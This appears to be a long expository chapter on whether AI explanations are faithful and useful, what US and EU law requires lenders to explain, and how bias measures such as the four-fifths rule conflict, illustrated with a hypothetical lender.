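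### Testing an explanation against the model

An explanation can look sensible and have almost nothing to do with the model. The best-known demonstration concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end. This destroys what the network has learned, so a faithful map should change. They also compared maps from networks trained on images with shuffled labels with maps from properly trained networks.

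Two of the methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps after the network's weights were randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave a mixed result. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several stages of randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative values soon bore no relation to the original. An ordinary edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced pictures much like some of the maps. A person judging by eye could therefore have accepted a map as an explanation of a network whose weights were random.

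Later work narrowed the finding. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods that leave the network's gradients unmodified do respond when its weights are randomized, so the failure is specific to methods that modify the gradients. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) reports that a variant of Guided Backpropagation still behaved like an edge detector when applied to one system for locating objects in images.

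A map can also pass the test by changing with the model and still be wrong or uninformative. Rudin shows one image for which the map of evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". Both maps show which part of the image the network used, but not how it used that part. Still, the test takes little effort and works for any kind of explanation. A regulator could ask the lender to scramble its credit model and check that the reasons change.

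### When explanations disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 of them had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan that disagreed about whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets, including records of 1,000 loan applicants and 4,937 US criminal defendants. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the inputs in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and negative when they tend to be reversed. For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative correlations for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had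 more inputs. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler model. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, 86% of the responses either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or gave no way to decide.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many conflicting explanation methods compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to agree. For example, the lender's two sets of SHAP values answer different questions. On this view, disagreement points to a fault only if the methods use the same baseline, explain the same output and treat missing details the same way. That is a good defence of the methods, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives one list of reasons and isn't told which question it answers.

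A method's settings can affect an explanation as much as the choice of method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes how a single method's results can change with how the user sets it to alter the input. *GRANITE* (2026) traces much of the disagreement between explanations to inputs that interact or are correlated, and reduces it by dividing the data into regions where these effects are small. The lender could do something similar by reporting that low income lowers the score by exactly 20 points for applicants with no late payment and exactly 40 for those with one, instead of averaging the two.

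The reasons can also depend on which model the lender picked. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) used SHAP throughout to compare models that made identical predictions, in 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the two rankings of inputs had a correlation below 0.5. The rankings differed mainly between different types of model, such as decision trees and linear models. In the paper's example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the leading reason is prior convictions in one and age in the other. Each explanation can be faithful to its own model. When a lender chooses a type of model for its accuracy, that choice also affects the reasons its applicants are given.

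Even retraining the same type of model on the same data can change the reasons. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs carry overlapping information, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties:

- faithful, so that it reflects the model;
- stable, so that it survives retraining;
- complete, so that it ranks every input without ties.

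The proof is short, and a computer has checked it. If two inputs carry overlapping information, training can produce equally good models that give them opposite orders of importance. An explanation that ranks the inputs must therefore reverse its ranking from one model to the other, unless it is wrong about one of them or calls a tie.

Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and the debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated. When a model is trained 20 times, changing only the random starting point, either input can rank first about half the time. Their remedy is to average the SHAP values of at least 25 models, which brings the rate of ranking flips below 1% and reports a tie where the inputs are interchangeable. The average is a better guide to what the data support, but it may not describe the one model that refused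 the applicant. The lender could avoid this mismatch by also making its decisions with the average of the 25 models.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even when methods disagree, one of them could be right, but Bilodeau and colleagues showed in *PNAS* in 2024 that for some questions a whole class of methods can do no better than guessing. Their theorem covers any attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the shares assigned to the inputs must add up to the difference between the score and the average score at the baseline. "Linear" means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the share it would get on its own.

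The question is how the model behaves near a particular case, for example whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Two models that use only income could both give her a score of 50 and average 80 across all applicants, so SHAP would assign her income −30 in each. A small pay rise could still increase her score in the first model and lower it in the second, where the score dips before it climbs. She would then need opposite advice in the two cases, even though the attribution is the same. The theorem generalises this to any rule that relies on the attribution alone. In the worst case, the rule's sensitivity (the chance of detecting a behaviour that is present) and specificity (the chance of correctly ruling out one that is absent) add up to no more than 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

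The theorem assumes that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood in question, which is almost always true. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to include shapes like the one that dips, as ordinary neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods give the right answer. If the lender could guarantee that its score never falls as income rises, the second model would be impossible, but we would then know that higher income doesn't lower the score because of the guarantee, not the attribution.

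A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and tested whether attributions could predict the effect of changing an input. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

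An alternative is to change the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. This can take many runs. In one worked case with ten inputs, it took about 20,000 runs to be over 90% sure of catching a model that responded to small changes. But this method tests the model's behaviour directly, and rerunning a credit model takes little computing power.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues extend the negative result and partly answer it. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model might treat other cases, beyond what the prediction already reveals. By this definition, SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be any decision tree, however deep, and counterfactuals are uninformative if it could be any smooth function. An applicant may know that £45,000 would have got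 her the loan, but without a limit on how abruptly the model's output can change, she can't infer that £46,000 would too.

Both kinds of explanation become informative when the model is simple enough, for example a tree of limited depth or a function whose output can't change too quickly. A regulator would therefore learn more from an explanation with a guarantee about the model's complexity. This definition of "informative" is demanding, though. The counterfactual about £45,000 may not meet it, but is still true, and useful to someone who can reach exactly that income.

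These results assume that the company is trying to explain its model honestly. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), a survey of more than 300 publications, cites demonstrations that a company can deliberately build a discriminatory model whose LIME and SHAP explanations appear fair. The survey concludes that post-hoc methods can't certify that a model's reasoning is fair. If a lender's list of reasons leaves out ethnicity and postcode, that is therefore weak evidence that its model ignores them.

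### Should the law require readable models?

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, companies should use readable models instead of explaining complex ones. An explanation that matched a complex model perfectly could replace it, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. An explanation model that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong for one case in ten, or 200 applicants a year at the hypothetical lender.

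Even when an explanation closely matches a system's decisions, it may use different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. Complexity also makes mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error.

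Counterfactuals can be exactly right about the case they describe, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong for them. The claim fits surrogates such as LIME much better. Results from Günther and colleagues also give it some support, because they suggest that post-hoc explanations are most reliable for models that are already fairly simple.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs, the kind most lenders have. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, and being able to read the results helped the team correct the data and improve its predictions by more than that. The three-rule list for predicting arrests was also about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. But experts designed COMPAS by hand,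 and by Rudin's own account it would be readable if its owner published it, so this comparison is better evidence that accuracy doesn't require secrecy than that it doesn't require complexity.

Others are less confident that interpretable models can match the accuracy of complex ones. Lundberg and Lee wrote that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision. In *Transparent AI* (2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues say that accuracy and interpretability don't necessarily conflict when the whole process of building a model is considered. These are general tendencies, so a lender would have to test both kinds of model on its own data. A loss of one percentage point in accuracy would mean 20 more wrong predictions among its 2,000 applicants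 each year. Some would lead it to lend to people who default, and others to refuse people who would have repaid.

Choosing explainability over accuracy could do much more harm in medicine. Ramachandram and colleagues imagine a diagnostic tool that is wrong 2% of the time but can't provide explanations, and a doctor who can explain everything but is wrong 15% of the time. They expect most people to hesitate to trust the tool, although choosing the doctor would mean 1,300 more wrong diagnoses for every 10,000 patients.

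A readable model can also mislead. Lasso, a standard technique for building short linear models, tends to keep one of two overlapping inputs and drop the other. According to Caraker and colleagues, which one it keeps can depend on chance. Someone reading the lender's model might conclude that the debt ratio doesn't matter, when another version of the model would have used it and left out income. The reader would be mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about borrowers, as with the FICO debt ratio. An experiment cited by Krishna and colleagues also found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at spotting a model's mistakes.

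These problems don't refute Rudin's argument, because complex models have them too and are harder to inspect. A readable model shows what the lender's system computed, but not whether the lender chose sensible inputs, or which of two faults was the "main" reason when the penalty came from having both.

Rudin proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would ban a black-box model wherever a readable model performs equally well, so it would not force a hospital to accept 1,300 more errors. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduces a black-box model to report how accurate readable alternatives are. According to Ramachandram and colleagues, most current laws rarely specify what counts as a sufficient explanation or how to evaluate one, so either rule would be more specific.

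Both rules depend on a fair comparison. A lender that wants to keep its complex model has little reason to put much effort into an interpretable alternative, and Rudin acknowledges that good ones take time and expertise to build. If the lender's own staff built the alternative, it might perform poorly only because they didn't try very hard.

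## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Whether an explanation helps depends on who receives it. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether the refusal was a mistake and how to get a loan next time. The loan officer who oversees the model has to decide whether to trust a particular score. An auditor has to find faults that the lender may not know about or may prefer to hide. Applicants now have fairly clear legal rights, but they don't always learn enough to use them. In experiments, explanations have done little to protect overseers from a bad model, and have helped auditors mainly when they already suspected what was wrong.

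### The reasons a US lender must give

Under Regulation B, a US lender must tell an applicant about a refusal within 30 days of receiving her complete application. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires the lender either to give its reasons or to tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. The lender's reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or that it followed its internal policy.

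The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This in effect requires faithfulness, although the bureau sets no test for it. The lender must name a real factor even if it would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of her car. But it doesn't have to say how or why the factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short. The bureau also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help.

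Lenders can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants, and the two comparisons can give different answers. Suppose the hypothetical lender approves scores of 60 and above, and refuses an applicant with a low income and a late payment. People who only just pass have a low income but no late payment, so a comparison with them makes the late payment the main reason for her refusal. If one applicant in ten has a low income and one in ten has a late payment, the average applicant loses 2 points for income and 1 for late payments. She loses 20 and 10, so a comparison with all applicants makes income the main reason. Both calculations leave out the scorecard's extra penalty for having both faults.

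The comparison with people who only just passed is more useful to her because it reflects the cut-off. If the lender raised the cut-off to 65, its lowest-scoring successful applicants would have a late payment but no low income, so the comparison would show low income as her fault, the only one she could fix to get the loan. The comparison with all applicants would also put income first, but it would do so at any cut-off.

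Two CFPB circulars used to apply these rules directly to AI. The bureau's 2022 circular told lenders to give specific reasons even if their model was too complex for them to identify those reasons, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB (2023) then told lenders that picking reasons from its sample checklist wasn't enough if those weren't the real reasons. The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including one on algorithmic scores in hiring (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

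Lenders must still explain refusals. Regulation B has no exception for complex models, and the commentary still requires accurate reasons. A lender that can't tell why its model refused someone therefore still can't write a notice that complies, although no circular now states this. The 2026 rule that ended disparate impact also changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special-purpose credit programmes (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026), but refusal notices were not among its main changes.

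### What the EU's top court held to be enough

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this meant a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice ruled that it did.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the agency had reached its prediction. Another court's expert recommended giving her the data, the formula and the value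 assigned to her for each factor. The expert also recommended giving her a list of scores that the same formula had produced over the surrounding year, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise or intelligible. The complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

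The lender's applicant might then learn that she would have got the loan without the late payment. This is easier to act on than a US notice that lists only "payment history". However, the judges left the final assessment to the Austrian court, and they didn't say how many counterfactuals a company must give or who should choose them. If the cut-off were 60, the lender could mention her income and leave out the late payment, even if the late payment would be easier for her to fix.

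Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further details were a trade secret, and Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in such cases. The Court of Justice rejected that rule. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides case by case how much the person may see.

This procedure also partly addresses the Austrian court's worry that a company could give a false explanation without anyone noticing. The applicant usually can't verify an explanation herself, but an authority that had the formula and her data could repeat the calculation. This would take time and expertise that may be hard to justify for a €10 phone contract.

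The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. But if the hypothetical lender's loan officer makes her own decision and treats the score as one consideration among several, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

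### Rights that cover decisions made with a person

EU consumer credit law now fills much of that gap. If the assessment of a borrower's creditworthiness involves automated processing, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) lets her ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, give her own view and request a review. These rights apply even if a person makes the final decision. If the lender refuses her application, it must tell her that the assessment was automated and how to contest the decision.

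These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from Austria's retail association. Each country has to write them into its own law, and not all did so in time. Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that the European Commission gave Spain two more months in October, and that borrowers there didn't yet have the new protections.

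Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers other important decisions, such as those in hiring. It lets the person affected ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the system is high-risk and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it probably matters more to a rejected job applicant than to a rejected borrower.

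Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Like the Act's monitoring duties, though, it seems to have no practical effect until the high-risk rules start in December 2027. Even then, it may cover fewer decisions than it appears to, because the European Union (2026) exempted older, unchanged systems from nearly the whole Act. If the lender's model dated from November 2027 and hadn't changed since, an applicant it refused in 2029 might have no right to an explanation under Article 86.

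All these rights work best when the mistake is in the data. If the late payment belonged to somebody else, the applicant can dispute it once the lender names it. If her data are correct but the model treats group B unfairly, the reasons she receives won't reveal that, because finding it requires a comparison with other applicants. Fixing the problem the lender named may not get her a loan later either. None of these laws requires the lender to approve her once she has fixed it, and by then the lender may have retrained the model or raised its cut-off.

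### Can explanations protect an overseer from a bad model?

The best-known test is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (JAMA, 2023). Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

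In some of the cases, the clinicians also saw a model's prediction. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see an explanation with the prediction, in the form of a heat map showing which parts of the X-ray had most influenced the model. The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models, for example to give patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with no AI.

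| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by much more than the standard model improved it. Explanations recovered only about two of the lost points, which could easily have been chance, since the results were consistent with anything from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heat maps came from GradCAM, which passed the randomisation tests in the 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, so unfaithful explanations aren't an obvious reason for the weak effect. A clinician could see a map highlight an irrelevant part of the X-ray and still accept the model's diagnosis.

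These were written cases, so clinicians might be more careful with real patients, or more rushed. About two thirds of the clinicians also hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased, which suggests that training might help. A later trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), gives some reason to doubt this. It studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Doctors who could consult ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice had no added errors. The trial was small, and it had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced the harm, only that it didn't prevent it.

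Explanations can also make people trust a system more than they should. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues had 220 doctors read chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area of the image marked, while others saw similar images from earlier cases. When the advice was right, doctors' accuracy was 92.8% with the marked area and 85.3% with the similar images. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively. Doctors also agreed with the AI more quickly when it marked the area, whether or not the advice was correct.

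A readable model doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Those who could see a simple model's inputs and weights were better at predicting what it would do, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. This task is closer to the loan officer's work than reading an X-ray is, since she also reads a table of facts and a number.

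Some evidence suggests that explanations can help. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They also accepted fewer when they could earn more by being right. The paper concludes that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, so an explanation helps if it makes checking easier.

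Much of the disagreement between the experiments could come from how easily people can check the explanations they receive. Anyone can see whether a highlighted route through a maze is open, but a highlighted patch of lung still needs an expert's judgment. A loan officer who reads that a late payment lowered a score can look for the payment in the file, but if she reads that income contributed −30, she has nothing to compare it with. These experiments suggest that the AI Act's rules on human oversight should require a provider to show that overseers catch known errors, because an explanation doesn't ensure that they will.

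### What an auditor can find

An auditor has more time than a loan officer and can examine many cases, but she often doesn't know what fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations would reveal a fault to someone who didn't know about it. The researchers added artefacts to training images, such as a small tag or a blurred background that appeared with one particular answer, so that a model would learn to rely on them.

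The tests covered feature attributions, explanations based on concepts that a person chooses in advance, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output. None was effective when the user didn't know what the artefact was. They did especially badly with the blur, which has no single location and so can't show up as a bright spot on a heat map the way a tag does. Feature attributions also suggested that models relied on artefacts they didn't use, so an auditor who relied on these explanations could reject a sound model as well as clear a faulty one.

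A lender's data are easier to audit in one respect, because every input has a name. If the model relied on a branch code, an attribution could list it. But the auditor would still have to realise that the code was a proxy for something else, such as the ethnic make-up of the area around the branch.

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal workings, doesn't yet give auditors a settled method either. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how the same network produced the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues say the field has no standard way to audit such findings, so an auditor who received only one of the two studies would have had little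 reason to doubt it.

The closest test of explanation tools for lending is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by FinRegLab, a US research organisation, working with the economists Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess. It evaluated open-source methods and tools from seven companies on credit models, covering three tasks that US lenders have to do: giving reasons for refusals, checking for discrimination and managing model risk. To test the reasons for refusals, the researchers changed the inputs a tool had identified and checked whether the prediction moved more than when they changed random inputs.

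Some tools could reliably identify the inputs that mattered, but their quality varied and none was best at every task. The results also depended on how people set up and used the tools. These findings are more encouraging than those from the image experiments, and they suggest that a regulator could reasonably require a lender to test its chosen tool on its own model.

The tools were less useful for deciding how to fix a model. Some could identify inputs associated with a gap between groups, but dropping those inputs did not effectively narrow the gap, partly because other inputs carry similar information. Automated searches for alternative models did better. An auditor who asks the lender to remove the inputs an explanation identifies could therefore make the model less accurate without making it much fairer.

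### Simple models or targeted audits

A regulator that can learn only a limited amount about a complex model might do better to require a readable one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) analyzes this choice mathematically, using a lender that chooses the algorithm and whose interests differ somewhat from the regulator's. Requiring a readable algorithm lets the regulator see everything, but may make predictions less accurate. If the regulator allows a complex one, the lender can pursue its own interests in the parts that the regulator's tools don't reveal.

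Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that a complex model would make 20 fewer wrong decisions a year than the best readable one, but that without an audit, the lender would also use the complexity to make 30 profitable refusals that the regulator considers wrong. If the regulator counts every wrong decision equally, it should require the readable model. An audit that prevented five of the bad refusals wouldn't change that, because the other 25 would still outnumber the 20 errors avoided. But an audit that prevented 20 of them would leave only ten, making the complex model the better choice.

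The result therefore depends on what the audit examines. Many explanation tools are designed to summarise a model's average behaviour while losing as little information as possible. Blattner and colleagues show that this is generally inefficient for a regulator, because the inputs that matter most on average may be unrelated to the conflict of interest. The regulator does better with a tool aimed at the source of the conflict, such as differences between racial groups or an excess of false positives.

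Blattner and colleagues conclude that a ban on complex models is inefficient if the conflict of interest is limited and complex models perform sufficiently better. Rudin would dispute that they perform sufficiently better on most lending data. When Blattner and colleagues applied their theory to consumer lending, complex models with targeted oversight did better than readable ones for both the lender and the regulator. That result counts against a general ban, although it doesn't show that every lender would gain as much. It also isn't independent of the FinRegLab study, since Blattner and Spiess worked on both.

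A targeted audit also requires the regulator to know where the lender's interests diverge from its own. Adebayo and colleagues found the same weakness with hidden artefacts, where explanations did not help people who didn't know what to look for. The lender must also be unable to manipulate the tool, which is a concern with LIME and SHAP. A regulator that suspects unfair treatment of group B could avoid some of that risk by comparing the lender's actual decisions for each group, which doesn't require an explanation of the model.

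## What does a bias test measure, and can a system pass every test?

A bias test compares one measure between groups, and the result depends on the measure chosen. The hypothetical lender's model treats groups A and B identically on two common measures but very differently on two others. No change to the model could make it equal on all four, because the groups have different base rates.

### Four measures of the same decisions

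The lender approves 800 applicants from group A, of whom 720 repay, and 600 from group B, of whom 540 repay. All the standard measures come from these counts and the base rates.

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | approved ÷ all applicants | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% |
| True positive rate | approved who repay ÷ all who would repay | 720 ÷ 800 = 90% | 540 ÷ 600 = 90% |
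| False positive rate | approved who default ÷ all who would default | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% | 60 ÷ 400 = 15% |
| Positive predictive value | approved who repay ÷ all approved | 720 ÷ 800 = 90% | 540 ÷ 600 = 90% |

Dividing 60% by 80% gives an impact ratio of 0.75. Researchers call equal selection rates statistical parity or demographic parity. Equal true and false positive rates are called error rate balance or equalised odds, and equal positive predictive values are called predictive parity.

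These measures matter to different people. A reliable borrower in group B has the same 90% chance of approval as a reliable borrower in group A, so she may see nothing wrong. The lender's investors can rely equally on an approval in either group. A community organisation may care more that group B gets a quarter fewer loans. The gap in false positive rates is harder to judge. The lender approves a much larger share of the unreliable applicants in group A, but this favours them only if a loan they can't repay is better for them than a refusal.

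A real lender can calculate only the selection rate and the positive predictive value directly from its records, because the other two measures depend on how refused applicants would have behaved. Bargh (2026) notes in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that equalised odds requires reliable data on true outcomes, which isn't always available. Statistical parity doesn't require outcome data, which helps to explain why many legal and professional frameworks use it.

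### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, which treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, comes from US employment law. Researchers now use the ratio well beyond hiring, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026).

The lender fails the test with a ratio of 0.75. It could pass by approving 40 more people from group B, or by refusing 50 more from group A, which would help nobody in group B. The ratio can also hide large differences in refusal rates when most people are approved. If a lender approved 99% of one group and 95% of another, it would pass with a ratio of 0.96 while refusing the second group five times as often.

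The rule is losing official support. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department published an opinion that the guidelines are unconstitutional (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). The department objected that they allow liability for effects alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. Effective 31 July, the federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own regulations. The law firm NT Lakis says this change has limited practical effect on private employers.

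The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on job discrimination, plans to go further and rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reports that the official agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the proposal to the White House for review. Rescinding the guidelines would not repeal the Civil Rights Act's own provisions on disparate impact. *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends those provisions as one of the few existing checks on automated hiring. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that the law's central question, whether a tool measures what the job requires, still suits AI.

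### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that a simple identity links the base rate to three of the measures. Let p be a group's base rate, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. In a group of N people, pN would repay, and the model approves p × TPR × N of them. For each of these, it also approves (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV people who will default. Dividing the number of approved defaulters by the (1 − p)N people who would default gives:

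FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

The lender's model has the same PPV and TPR in both groups, so the last two factors are about 0.111 and 0.9 for both. The first factor is 0.8/0.2 = 4 for group A and 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for group B. The false positive rates therefore have to be 40% and 15%. If the lender made these rates equal, the TPR or the PPV would have to differ between the groups.

Suppose the system rejected 50 more of the applicants in group A who would default, and no one else. In both groups, it would then approve 90% of applicants who would repay and 15% of those who would default, so its error rates would match. But 96% of approved borrowers in group A would repay (720 of 750), compared with 90% in group B.

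This conflict lay behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova checked data on 6,150 defendants and found that both claims were essentially right. Recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so a tool with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

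Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions:

- calibration, so that among people with a score of 70%, for example, 70% repay in each group;
- the same average score in both groups for people who would repay;
- the same average score in both groups for people who would not.

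The lender's base rates show why these conflict. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average for people who would not, and suppose both are the same across groups. Then 0.8x + 0.2y = 0.8 in group A, and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 in group B. The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which means the model never makes a mistake.

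Kleinberg and colleagues found only two exceptions, perfect prediction and equal base rates. The lender's two groups have different base rates, so the second does not apply. A perfect model would meet the first, but it would approve exactly the 800 and 600 people who would repay. The impact ratio would be 0.75, so the lender would fail the four-fifths rule without making any errors.

This is because a group's selection rate equals p × TPR ÷ PPV, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have the same TPR and PPV, their impact ratio is the ratio of their base rates. Equal error rates don't produce equal selection rates either when base rates differ. The gap between the selection rates is then the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR), which is zero only if the model approves reliable and unreliable applicants equally often. Bargh therefore recommends checking whether base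 rates differ before enforcing statistical parity.

### How much does the impossibility matter?

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few people demand. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many combinations of TPR, FPR and PPV remain possible if each may differ slightly between groups. It found many combinations when the tolerance was five percentage points and base rates differed by less than 20 points. It describes base-rate gaps of 10 to 15 points as common.

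They derived a formula for a version of the problem that uses accuracy in place of PPV. If r is the tolerance divided by the gap in base rates, the share of possible error rates that can satisfy all three tests is 4r − 4r². The lender's gap is 20 points, so a five-point tolerance gives r = 0.25 and a share of 75%. These combinations are arithmetically possible, but the lender's data may not support any of them.

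With a five-point tolerance, the lender's present model fails because its false positive rates differ by 25 points. The lender could pass by approving only the safest applicants. Suppose it approved 410 people from group A, of whom 400 repaid, and 308 from group B, of whom 300 repaid. The true positive rate would be 50% in both groups, the false positive rate 5% in A and 2% in B, and the positive predictive value about 97.5% in both. The model would pass all three tests, but the lender would refuse 700 people who would have repaid, up from 140. The impact ratio would still be 0.75.

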